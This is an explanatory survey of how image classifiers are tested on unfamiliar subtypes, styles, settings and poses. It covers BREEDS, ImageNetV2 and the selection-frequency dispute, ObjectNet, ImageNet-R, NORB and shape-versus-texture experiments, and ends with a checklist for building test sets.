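When trained only on the source half, newer network designs lose almost as much accuracy between source and target as older ones. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained five designs from scratch on Living-17 and Non-living-26. On Living-17, accuracy fell from 86.8% on the source to 53.8% on the target for AlexNet (2012), and from 89.4% to 57.3% for ConvNeXt-T (2022). Across both tasks and all five designs, the loss was between 29 and 39 percentage points.

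The networks also remained confident when they were wrong. A network's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chooses. On Living-17, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by about 32 points, but its average confidence fell by only 9. When Su and colleagues corrupted pictures of familiar subtypes enough to lower the network's accuracy by the same amount, its confidence fell by 19 points. A user who relies on confidence to catch errors would therefore get less warning when the subtype is unfamiliar than when the picture is corrupted.

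Generative classifiers might do better, although the evidence comes from other tests. Most classifiers learn how probable each label is for a given picture, but a generative classifier learns what the pictures in each class look like and chooses the class under which a new picture is most probable. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that this makes shortcuts less of a problem, because the classifier has to model the whole picture rather than one convenient feature. They trained generative classifiers from scratch on five datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. In all five, accuracy on the worst or unfamiliar groups was higher than with standard training. On tissue images from a hospital absent from training, for example, accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 78.3% for standard training. A new hospital is a change of source rather than of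 subtype, so the advantage may not carry over to the BREEDS tasks.

The gap can disappear in a model with broad earlier training. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports scores for CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions from the web. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a bear", with no training on the task itself. On Living-17 it scored 89.8% on the source subtypes and 93.7% on the target subtypes. On Entity-30 it scored 70.2% and 70.3%.

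CLIP's training data very probably included polar bears and most of the other target subtypes, so these scores are not evidence that it generalises to subtypes it has never seen. Its higher score on the target half of Living-17 suggests that a random split can produce halves of unequal difficulty.

Further training on the source subtypes can bring back the gap between source and target accuracy. A method called SWAT trains CLIP on a few labelled source photographs and related pictures from the web. It raised source accuracy on Entity-30 from 70.2% to 92.8%, while target accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.4%. Lighter fine-tuning on the labelled photographs alone raised source accuracy to 81.9% and target accuracy to 75.6%.

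### The choice of held-out subtypes

Four kinds of bear can be split into a source pair and a target pair in six ways. If the draw had put polar bears and black bears together in the source, black fur would have been a much less useful shortcut, and the target test might have been easier. The score for a class therefore depends partly on which split is randomly drawn.

Santurkar and colleagues tested this dependence by replacing the random split with deliberately easy and hard ones. In an easy split, the source and target subtypes are close relatives in the hierarchy. For dogs, each side might have some terriers and some hounds. In a hard split, the subtypes are further apart. All the terriers could be in the source and all the hounds in the target, for example. Source accuracy was about the same across splits, but target accuracy varied widely and was lowest for the hard splits. These differences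 largely disappeared after they retrained the last layer on the target subtypes.

Results can also vary considerably between random splits. Mukherjee, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks Helps in Subpopulation Shift*, kept the training half of Living-17 but made two alternative target sets. A standard network scored 57.0% on the original target and 53.5% and 53.0% on the alternatives. They also built a smaller task with ten classes and trained a network on each half in turn. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 49.5% in one direction (a relative accuracy of 0.58) and from 77.7% to 55.5% in the other (0.71).

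These differences are as large as many of the gains reported for new training methods. For example, Mukherjee and colleagues' method, which trains a network to predict broad groups before narrower ones, raised target accuracy by 3.5 points on Living-17 and 0.9 points on Non-living-26. A comparison on a single split can still be fair if every method uses the same one, but the size of a gain may differ on other splits. Averaging over several random splits would give a steadier estimate.

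The number of subtypes in the training data matters even more. Su and colleagues also used a task with 25 classes, some of which had far more training subtypes than others. With 117 kinds of dog in training, accuracy on dogs was 98.7% for familiar kinds and 96.0% for unfamiliar ones. With three kinds of big cat in training, accuracy on big cats was 96.0% for familiar kinds and 5.3% for unfamiliar ones. The task also had a separate class for cats, so the classifier may have labelled some of the unfamiliar big cats as cats.

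Dogs and big cats differ in other ways, so Su and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They kept the number of training pictures per class fixed and varied only how many subtypes the pictures covered. As the number of subtypes increased from one to four, accuracy on unfamiliar subtypes rose from 26.1% to 45.8%, while accuracy on familiar ones rose only from 79.8% to 85.8%.

Living-17 and Non-living-26 are severe tests because they have just two training subtypes per class. Their scores may be a poor guide to the performance of a classifier trained on a hundred breeds of dog. Su and colleagues found much smaller losses, of 7 to 13 points, with iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. They used 25 biological orders as the classes, trained networks on half of the roughly 6,850 species, and tested them on the rest.

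### Absent subtypes and rare subtypes

BREEDS removes the target subtypes from training completely. In many real datasets a subtype is present but rare, and it becomes more common once people start using the classifier. Researchers often call both situations "subpopulation shift". They can be written in the same notation:

P(source) = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … + αₙPₙ

P(target) = β₁P₁ + β₂P₂ + … + βₙPₙ

Here P₁ is the distribution of pictures of subtype 1, α₁ is that subtype's share of the training data and β₁ is its share of the test data. In a frequency shift, the shares differ between training and test but every α is above zero, whereas in BREEDS α is zero for every target subtype.

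A developer can correct for the shift by reweighting the training data if a subtype is rare there, but not if it is absent. If Dalmatians make up 2% of the dogs in training and 50% of the dogs in use, a developer who knows these shares can give each training Dalmatian 0.50 ÷ 0.02 = 25 times its usual weight. If the training data contain no Dalmatians, there are no pictures to reweight, and the classifier can succeed only by using features it learned from other breeds.

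Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets and sorted the results by type of shift. They call a subtype's absence "attribute generalization" and its rarity "attribute imbalance". The algorithms had no subtype labels in the main comparison, so they could not directly apply weights like the one above. Many helped when whole classes were rare or when the training data contained a shortcut. The algorithms improved results only a little for rare subtypes and not at all overall for absent ones. On Living-17, standard training scored 27.7% on the worst class, and the best algorithm scored 33.1%.

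*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) also uses the BREEDS hierarchy to group ImageNet's labels into domains, but it varies how common each domain is without removing any. It studies classifiers that return a set of possible labels, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. That guarantee can fail if the classifier is less reliable on the domains that become more common.

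### Subtypes from different places

The subtype of an object found in a home can depend on where people live and how much they earn. A stove may be a gas cooker in one home and an open hearth in another, and soap may come as a bar or in a pump bottle. Dollar Street, a project of the Swedish foundation Gapminder, collects photographs of objects in homes around the world and records each household's income.

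In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested publicly available recognition systems on these photographs. The systems did relatively poorly on objects from countries with low household incomes. DeVries and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in the objects, such as dish soap, and in their surroundings, such as toothbrushes kept outside a bathroom.

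Unlike a BREEDS split, a geographic test usually changes several things at once. For example, a new kind of soap may also be in an unfamiliar room with different lighting. The tester also usually doesn't know whether that kind of soap was absent from the training data or only rare. The advantage is that nobody had to invent the split, since these are objects people own.

GeoDE, a dataset by Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023), has 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object from six world regions. Its makers asked people in each region to take the photographs rather than collecting images from the web. Every region therefore has pictures of the same classes, which makes it easier to compare accuracy between regions.

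The same problem arises in satellite pictures, because buildings and land use look different from one continent to another. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* tests CLIP on fMoW, a collection of such pictures. After fine-tuning on a few labelled pictures from the Americas, CLIP scored 39.6% on new pictures from the Americas, 34.7% on Europe and 23.1% on Africa. Before fine-tuning, its scores were 18.4%, 18.7% and 15.7%. Fine-tuning on the Americas improved accuracy in all three regions, but it widened the gap between the Americas and Africa from about 3 points to more than 16.

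## How are test images with new styles and settings collected?

The BREEDS tasks reuse ImageNet photographs. But ImageNet has few drawings and few photographs of chairs lying on their sides, so testing a classifier on those requires collecting new images. These may also be harder for unrelated reasons, such as extra clutter or doubtful labels, which lower target accuracy.

| Test set | What changes | Classes | Images |
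|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | As little as possible | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| ObjectNet | Rotation, background and viewpoint | 313 | 50,000 |
| ImageNet-R | Photographs become art, cartoons, toys and so on | 200 | 30,000 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Photographs become black-and-white drawings | 1,000 | About 50,000 |
| PACS | Four styles, any of which can be held out | 7 | About 10,000 |
| DomainNet | Six styles, any of which can be held out | 345 | About 600,000 |
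| ImageNet-A | Only photographs that one network got wrong | 200 | 7,500 |

### Repeating ImageNet's own procedure

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2 by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. It gives an idea of how much accuracy can fall without any deliberate change in style or setting, so it can serve as a control for test sets that do make such changes.

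They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for each class, mostly among pictures from the year after ImageNet's collection ended. They sorted the results by upload date, because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might depend on classifiers trained on ImageNet. Workers on Mechanical Turk then looked at 48 candidates at a time and selected those that showed the class. At least ten workers judged each image. The team also removed near-duplicates of ImageNet pictures and reviewed the final set by hand. They kept 10,000 of 208,145 candidates.

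Networks typically lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new images. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and PNASNet, the best network on the original images, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking of the networks hardly changed.

The team repeated the procedure for CIFAR-10. Networks lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on the new images, but people's average accuracy did not change significantly. A network trained to tell the old CIFAR-10 images from the new ones was right at most 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two sets of images can therefore be very hard to tell apart and still differ in difficulty for networks.

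One possible explanation was that developers had spent years tuning their networks on the same test images. Recht and colleagues thought this unlikely to be the main cause, because newer networks had been through more of this tuning but lost slightly less accuracy. They suspected small differences in how people had judged the images. To investigate, they drew three test sets from the same candidates, using each image's selection frequency:

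selection frequency = workers who selected the image ÷ workers who saw it

| How they chose ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets came from the same website and passed the same manual review, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points. A designer can therefore create or remove a drop in accuracy by changing how much agreement among workers an image needs. A strict threshold removes mislabelled thrones, but workers may also reject the correctly labelled, odd-looking thrones that a test of semantic variation needs.

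### The dispute over selection frequency

The matched set looked about as easy as the original, whose images had an average selection frequency of 0.71. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching had failed, because ten votes give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would select an image.

Suppose every photograph is either clear, so that 90% of people would select it, or unclear, so that 50% would. In ImageNet, which people have already filtered, 90% of the photographs are clear. Among the unfiltered Flickr candidates, only 30% are. Take one photograph from each source that got 7 votes out of 10. A clear photograph gets exactly 7 votes with probability 0.057, and an unclear one with probability 0.117. After weighting these by how common each kind is in each source, the ImageNet photograph has an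 82% chance of being clear, and the Flickr photograph only 17%. With many more voters, we should expect about 83% to select the ImageNet photograph and 57% to select the Flickr one. The Flickr photograph is therefore probably harder to classify, even though both got the same number of votes.

Engstrom and colleagues also worked out a simple mathematical model, in which selection frequencies follow beta distributions, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. With *n* votes per image, the matched set is a mixture of two distributions:

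share that follows ImageNet = n ÷ (n + α + β)

share that follows unfiltered Flickr = (α + β) ÷ (n + α + β)

Here α and β set the shape of the curves. If both are 2, ten votes per image give a set that is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like unfiltered Flickr. Forty votes raise the ImageNet share to 91%, and further votes reduce the bias without ever removing it completely.

They then showed each image to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet's images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2's, so the new images were indeed harder for people to identify. Finally, they estimated how accurate the networks would have been if the matching had worked.

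| Correction | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting ImageNetV2 with the new votes | 5.7 points |
| The same, with a standard correction for small samples | 4.6 points |
| A statistical model of the true selection frequencies | 3.6 points |

The last estimate has a margin of error of 1.5 points. It implies that the failed matching accounts for 8.1 points of the 11.7-point gap, or about 70%. The exact figure depends on the statistical model, but the original votes also gave evidence of the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of those votes per image instead of ten, the gap grew from 12 to 14 points.

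Several things could explain the remaining 3.6 points. Some workers select images more readily than others, which the model doesn't account for. Two generations of workers have also accepted ImageNet's images, while only the later generation has accepted ImageNetV2's. Tuning on the old test images could also contribute, since newer networks no longer clearly lose less accuracy than older ones after the correction.

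The two teams agree on much: Recht and colleagues had already suspected the annotation process, and Engstrom and colleagues found a specific fault in it and estimated its size. On either account, a network's accuracy can drop by about 12 points on a newly collected test set even when the style and setting stay the same.

### ObjectNet and assigned settings

People choose which photographs to share on Flickr, and they tend to choose pictures of objects in their usual places and positions. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, instead paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, in settings assigned at random. The procedure had six steps:

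1. **Choosing classes.** The team listed 420 household objects. They dropped 55 that were hard to move, unsafe, private or confusing (people disagreed about what an armband is, for example) and 52 that were too rare. This left 313.
2. **Finding an object.** Each Mechanical Turk worker saw ten object names and picked one that they had at home, or asked for ten more. The system offered rarer objects more often to keep the classes balanced.
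3. **Assigning a setting.** The worker was given one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, which makes 600 combinations.
4. **Giving instructions.** Workers did not see a picture of the object, since that might have led them to choose similar ones. Instead, their phone showed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning into the required position. They lined up the object with the box and took the photograph.
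5. **Checking.** Workers confirmed that the picture showed the right object and was not too blurry. Reviewers then checked every image, but rejected only clear violations, so as not to lose objects that are hard for people to recognise.
6. **Removing images.** The team kept 50,000 of 95,824 photographs. In 23% of the originals, the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real object. Another 20% came from places where many workers shared the same rooms, and 10% had the wrong background or showed faces or private information. Some images had more than one of these problems.

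Workers spent about 1.5 minutes on each object and earned about $10 an hour, so the photographs probably cost around $24,000 in wages. Barbu and colleagues released no training set and prohibited training on the images. They also gave each image a one-pixel red border to help people find copies in other datasets.

The team reported that the performance of six networks from 2012 to 2018 dropped by 40–45% from ImageNet to ObjectNet. The comparison covers only the 113 classes that the two collections share. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports 18,574 ObjectNet images in those classes.

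Critics have questioned how much of this drop is due to the assigned settings. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that the networks had to classify whole scenes containing several objects, rather than the target object alone. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) adds that ImageNet's training pictures are less cluttered, and recommends scoring methods that allow for several objects in one picture. If the target is a chair beside a table, a network that outputs "table" gets no credit, even though there is a table in the picture. Barbu and colleagues, however, describe their objects as mostly centred and many of their backgrounds as fairly uncluttered. Both sides accept that networks do poorly on the images, but clutter could account for part of the drop.

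Every image has a record of its assigned room, angle and rotation, so a tester can compare accuracy across each factor. But each class has only about 160 images for 600 combinations, so most combinations are missing. The procedure also leaves colour, texture and shape uncontrolled, and testers can control these more precisely with computer-generated images.

### ImageNet-R and new styles

The team that built ImageNet had told its workers to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings", as *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) points out. Although some drawings got through, renditions were therefore an obvious choice for a test of new styles. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced ImageNet-R, where the R stands for renditions. The procedure had five steps:

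1. **Choosing classes.** The team picked 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, favouring those that people often depict. Strawberries were easier to find than radiators, for example. They also avoided classes that workers would struggle to tell apart in a drawing, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers.
2. **Searching.** They searched mainly on Flickr, combining the name of a class with a style, as in "lighthouse cartoon". Other styles included origami, embroidery, sculpture, tattoos and toys.
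3. **Selecting.** Mechanical Turk workers picked out the true renditions of each class, using a modified version of the ImageNetV2 interface.
4. **Checking.** Graduate students went through the selected images and removed those with wrong labels or more than one possible label.
5. **Adding drawings.** The team added line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch after removing mirrored duplicates and other faulty images. The final set has 30,000 images.

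In the original tests, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 92.1% on ordinary photographs of these 200 classes and 36.1% on the renditions. A fair comparison needs the same 200 classes for both figures, because choosing among 200 fairly distinct classes is easier than choosing among all 1,000.

*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) notes that some renditions lack the natural textures that networks rely on. But a cartoon lighthouse may also have a distorted shape and no background, so a failure on ImageNet-R does not show that the missing texture caused it.

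### Other collections of styles

ImageNet-Sketch, which papers often shorten to ImageNet-S, changes the style more uniformly. Haohan Wang and colleagues built it in 2019 by searching Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name, with results limited to black and white. They deleted wrong images by hand. If a class then had fewer than 50 drawings, they added flipped and rotated copies, so the images are not all independent. AlexNet scored about 12% on the set.

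PACS and DomainNet contain every class in several domains, so a tester can train a classifier on some domains and test it on another. PACS, from 2017, covers photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes, including dogs, guitars and houses. Its designers combined existing photograph and sketch collections with images from web searches. DomainNet, from 2019, has photographs, paintings, sketches, clip art, infographics and quick doodles from an online drawing game. Its designers found most of the other images through web searches and kept an image only if two annotators agreed on it.

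Holding out each domain in turn shows whether a result depends on one particular style. But developers usually start with a network already trained on ImageNet photographs, so photographs are not really new to it even when the tester holds them out.

Designers can also split existing images using their metadata. *The Many Faces of Robustness* does this with street-level pictures of shopfronts, for example by testing on images taken with a different camera than the training images.

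### Scores in 2026

Bang, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models*, report scores for two versions of CLIP without further training:

| Test set | CLIP with ResNet-50 | CLIP with ViT-B/16, a newer design |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 56.5% | 63.5% |
| ImageNetV2 | 50.8% | 59.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 55.9% | 75.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 31.5% | 44.1% |
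| ImageNet-A | 27.0% | 54.7% |

ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, so the newer version's higher score there than on ImageNet doesn't show that drawings are easier for it to classify. On ImageNet-Sketch, which has the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet, both versions score at least about 20 points lower than on ImageNet. The best method that Bang and colleagues tested reached 55.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. It adapts during the test and can request the correct labels of some images for use on later ones. As with the BREEDS tasks, CLIP's training data very probably included similar images.

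Networks with narrower training still do very badly. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained networks on TinyImageNet, a smaller collection with 200 classes. With standard training, accuracy was 58.7% on TinyImageNet, 10.6% on ImageNet-R and 1.9% on ImageNet-A. Using written descriptions of the classes to guide training raised these figures to 65.6%, about 15% and 2.9%.

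### Keeping only the failures

Scores on ImageNet-A are very low partly because of how the dataset was built. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues gathered photographs of ImageNet classes and kept only those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The photographs are real and unaltered, but a score on them means something different from a score on ObjectNet or ImageNet-R.

Suppose that networks A and B each correctly label 8,000 of 10,000 photographs, and a designer keeps the 2,000 that A got wrong. A therefore scores 0% on this set. If B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, B will get about 1,600 of the 2,000 right and score about 80%. If B shares 1,500 of A's mistakes, it will score 25%. B is equally accurate on the original photographs in both cases, so its score on the filtered set depends on how many of A's mistakes it shares.

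Filtering by failure also concentrates labelling errors. If 100 of the 10,000 photographs have the wrong label, A will appear to fail on nearly all of them. Unless someone removes them, they will make up about 5% of the filtered set, compared with 1% of the original photographs.

A set like ImageNet-A helps researchers find weaknesses that several networks share, but it can't be used to measure how much accuracy falls on unusual photographs in general. ObjectNet has a milder version of this problem, since Barbu and colleagues removed photographs of screens partly because networks classified them easily. But those photographs also broke the instructions, which was a good reason to remove them regardless of how the networks performed.

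### Leaves from four countries

Many researchers test classifiers on new settings by training on one existing dataset and testing on another. This takes little effort, but it usually changes several factors at once. Gamage and Talagala (2026) did this in *Statistical Machine Learning for Medicinal Plant Leaves Classification*, with leaf collections from Sri Lanka, China, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The classes were leaf shapes, such as needle, heart and diamond, so different species were subtypes of the same class.

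Three standard algorithms scored between 71% and 98% when the training and test leaves came from the same collection, but only between 23% and 50% when the leaves came from different collections. Heart-shaped leaves were especially hard, with an accuracy of at most 13%.

The collections differ in species and in almost everything else. The Sri Lankan pictures came from a phone, the Chinese ones from scanners and digital cameras, and the British ones are plain black-and-white silhouettes. The proportions of each shape and the way people applied the labels may also differ.

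Gamage and Talagala suggest that differences in image collection may be one cause. Colour is unlikely to be the main problem, because accuracy stayed at or below 50% when they used only shape measurements. The coordinates of the leaf's centre were among the most important measurements for classifying the Sri Lankan leaves, and these may depend partly on how the photographer placed the leaf. If the other collections also contain patterns that come from how the images were taken, a classifier could learn to rely on them and then fail on images from elsewhere. To separate the causes, someone would need to photograph the same leaves with each type of equipment, or new species with the same equipment.

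### A checklist for building a test set

1. Write down what each class includes before collecting any images, and drop classes on which people disagree.
2. Choose the factor to change, and record the source, camera, date and setting of every image.
3. Collect a control set of ordinary images with the same searches, workers and checks. If a classifier scores 90% on the old test, 80% on the control and 50% on the sketches, about 10 points of the drop come from collection and 30 from the change to sketches.
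4. Find and select images without using a classifier's output, including search rankings that may depend on one.
5. Use one group of workers to select images and a separate group to measure how well people agree on them.
6. Tell reviewers to reject wrong labels but keep odd-looking instances, and report accuracy at several levels of agreement.
7. Search for near-duplicates of the training images with more than one measure of similarity.
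8. Label every object in a picture that belongs to one of the classes, or crop the picture to the target.
9. Compare old and new images using the same classes, and test people on both.
10. Finish all corrections before running any classifier on the set, and mark the published images so that others can find copies in training data.

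## How are shape, texture and pose varied one at a time?

Collected images usually differ in several factors at once. To find out which factor makes a classifier fail, a test designer needs images that differ in only one. People rarely take such photographs by chance, so designers make the images by photographing objects in a studio, rendering 3D models, or editing and generating pictures with software.

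### Toys on a turntable

LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004), in *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*, built an early test of this kind, called NORB. They used 50 toys, ten from each of five categories: four-legged animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars. They painted every toy the same bright green to remove colour and texture as clues to its category, and rescaled the pictures to remove size as a clue. A computer controlled a turntable, two cameras and four lights. They photographed each toy from 9 camera heights and 36 directions under 6 lighting patterns, which made 1,944 pairs of pictures per toy.

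Five toys from each category went into the training set and the other five into the test set. The main experiment used every second direction, which gave each set 24,300 pairs covering the same poses and lighting. The test trucks therefore had new shapes, but their poses and lighting had appeared in training.

| Classifier | Error on the new toys |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 80% |
| Linear classifier | 30.2% |
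| Nearest-neighbour lookup on the raw pixels | 18.4% |
| Support vector machine, which compares a picture with selected training pictures | 12.6% to 13.9% |
| Convolutional network, which applies small learned filters across the picture | 6.6% |

LeCun and colleagues were surprised that the lookup worked at all. They warn that the test is unrealistically easy for methods that match whole pictures, because the lighting patterns are identical in both halves, the backgrounds are plain and every toy is centred. The test images therefore stay close to the training images even though the toys are new. For example, a new truck facing left under one lamp can match a training truck in the same pose and lighting.

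Small changes were enough to upset this matching. When LeCun and colleagues moved the test toys by up to three pixels and slightly altered their size, tilt, brightness and contrast, support vector machines trained on the centred pictures had error rates of 34% to 48%. The convolutional network's error rate was 7.1%, but it had trained on altered pictures. With cluttered backgrounds, its error rate was 16.7% using pictures from both cameras and 39.9% using pictures from only one.

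NYU's official dataset page, *THE NORB DATASET, V1.0*, specifies which toys belong in the training and test halves. Results that use these halves come from a single draw of five toys per category. The main split also has no new pictures of the training toys, so source accuracy can't be measured and compared with the error on new toys.

Drawn shapes allow even tighter control. In *Learning Abstract Classes using Deep Learning*, Stabinger, Rodríguez-Sánchez and Piater (2016) trained the GoogLeNet network to tell horizontal shapes from vertical ones. After training on about 100 filled rectangles per class, it classified filled ellipses almost perfectly. A network trained on outlines of rectangles did much worse on filled rectangles, although only the drawing style had changed. Training on outlines of many random shapes worked better.

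The hardest test used random shapes with stripes at right angles to their orientation. Networks trained on different random sets of outlines ranged from perfect accuracy to chance, and their training error did not predict which would succeed.

### Rendered objects

A renderer can turn a 3D model to any angle, including ones missing from NORB, such as an upside-down truck. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 30 models of vehicles and street objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light, on a plain background. Each model came from a different ImageNet class. Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, labelled 83% of ordinary views correctly. When the rotation and position were chosen at random, its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%.

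A person might also have got some of the other 97% wrong. The random poses varied in distance as well as rotation, and the network's correct answers were mostly for objects close to the camera. Alcorn and colleagues call labelling an object in an arbitrary pose "an ill-posed task".

A more controlled experiment began with poses that the network classified correctly and changed one setting at a time. Tipping the object forwards or backwards by a random amount typically caused an error 83% of the time, compared with 42% for moving it sideways. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees.

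They also added random poses of the 30 objects to the training data of another network, AlexNet. Its error on new poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The network had learned to recognise particular objects from many angles, but little of this carried over to a different bus or truck. It had seen only one model per class in unusual poses, so it had little chance to learn which features all buses share when seen from below.

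*When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (Madan, Henry and colleagues, 2020) tested whether more varied training data helps networks recognise new combinations of category and viewpoint. For a network trained on a Ford Thunderbird from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer from the side, a side view of the Thunderbird is a new combination of a familiar car and a familiar angle.

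Their design is a grid with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. One dataset has photographs of toys in six categories from six directions, which makes 36 cells. They held out six cells, one from each row and column, and trained networks on varying numbers of the other 30. The total number of training pictures stayed the same, so training on more cells meant using fewer pictures from each. They did the same with rendered pictures of five car models from five ranges of angle, and with handwritten digits in different positions and sizes.

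As the number of training pairings grew, accuracy on the held-out pairings rose substantially, while accuracy on new pictures of familiar pairings fell somewhat. Madan and colleagues checked that the gain did not come just from training on angles closer to the test angles. Su and colleagues found a similar benefit from training on more subtypes.

The networks had to name both the category and the viewpoint. Two separate networks, one for each question, did far better on new pairings than one network that answered both, although the single network did as well or slightly better on familiar pairings. To look for an explanation, Madan and colleagues measured the activity of individual units inside the networks on a scale from 0 to 1. For the category that activates a unit most, they calculated:

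invariance to viewpoint = 1 − (highest average activity across viewpoints − lowest)

If a unit's activity for the Thunderbird ranges from 0.8 to 0.9 across the viewpoints, its invariance is 0.9. A unit that is always inactive would also score well on this measure, so it is combined with selectivity, which compares activity for the preferred category with activity for the rest. Networks whose units scored higher on the combined measure also did better on new pairings. This is a correlation, but it links success on the test to something like the invariance the test is meant to detect.

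Larger rendered sets now cover many factors at once. Florian Bordes and colleagues at Meta used a video-game engine to make PUG, released in 2023. Its animal set includes all 215,040 combinations of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles, whereas ObjectNet lacks most of its possible combinations. Another PUG set has 88,328 pictures of 724 3D models from 151 ImageNet classes and changes one factor at a time, so a tester can compare each picture with an unaltered one.

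### A cat with an elephant's skin

In the best-known test of shape and texture, each image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues first tried removing texture by turning photographs into black silhouettes or line drawings. Networks did worse than people on these, but the result was ambiguous because networks tend to do badly on any unfamiliar kind of picture. Geirhos and colleagues therefore wanted more natural-looking images that contained both shape and texture.

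They began with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, covering 16 classes such as cat, elephant, bottle and clock. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks labelled correctly. Then they used style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images. They left out the 80 images in which the shape and texture came from the same class.

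Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture and told them that there was no right answer. The score ignores answers that match neither part of the image:

shape share = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

| Tested on the conflicting images | Shape share |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
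| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

ResNet-50's top answer for an image of a cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant". Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture, while people rely more on shape. People still tended to answer by shape when told to answer by texture.

They also showed that the preference depends on the training data. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that its texture no longer indicated its class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape share of 81%. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for standard training. Training on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones raised accuracy to 76.7%. However, relying more on shape does not always help with new subtypes. Training with restyled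 pictures lowered target accuracy on the BREEDS animals.

### Removing one cue at a time

One objection is that style-transfer images contain more texture than shape. The transferred texture covers the background as well as the object, so an image of a cat may have elephant skin from edge to edge. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) tested this by making the backgrounds white and then gradually restoring them. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion to the amount of background restored.

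In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) make the same objection and add two more. The transferred "texture" can also include colours and pieces of outline. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

They replaced the conflict with a test that weakens one cue and measures how much accuracy remains. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 classes and altered them in four ways:

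- To disrupt overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear, they shuffled a 6 × 6 grid.
- To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written class names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

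| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks like ResNet-50 rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in preference for texture. The pattern held for 88% of ImageNet's classes, with exceptions such as zebras and stone walls. But networks trained on satellite pictures relied more on texture, and many of those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

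The comparison between cues is less reliable than it looks in the table, because the alterations differ in strength. On scales where an unaltered picture scores 1, Burgert and colleagues found that the 6 × 6 shuffle left a shape score of 0.18, while the filter left a texture score of 0.52. These scales measure different things, but the shuffle may have removed more shape than the filter removed texture. People saw the same pictures, so their results give a baseline for each alteration. The standard ResNet-50 scored 49 points below them when local shape was disrupted and 18 points below when texture was weakened.

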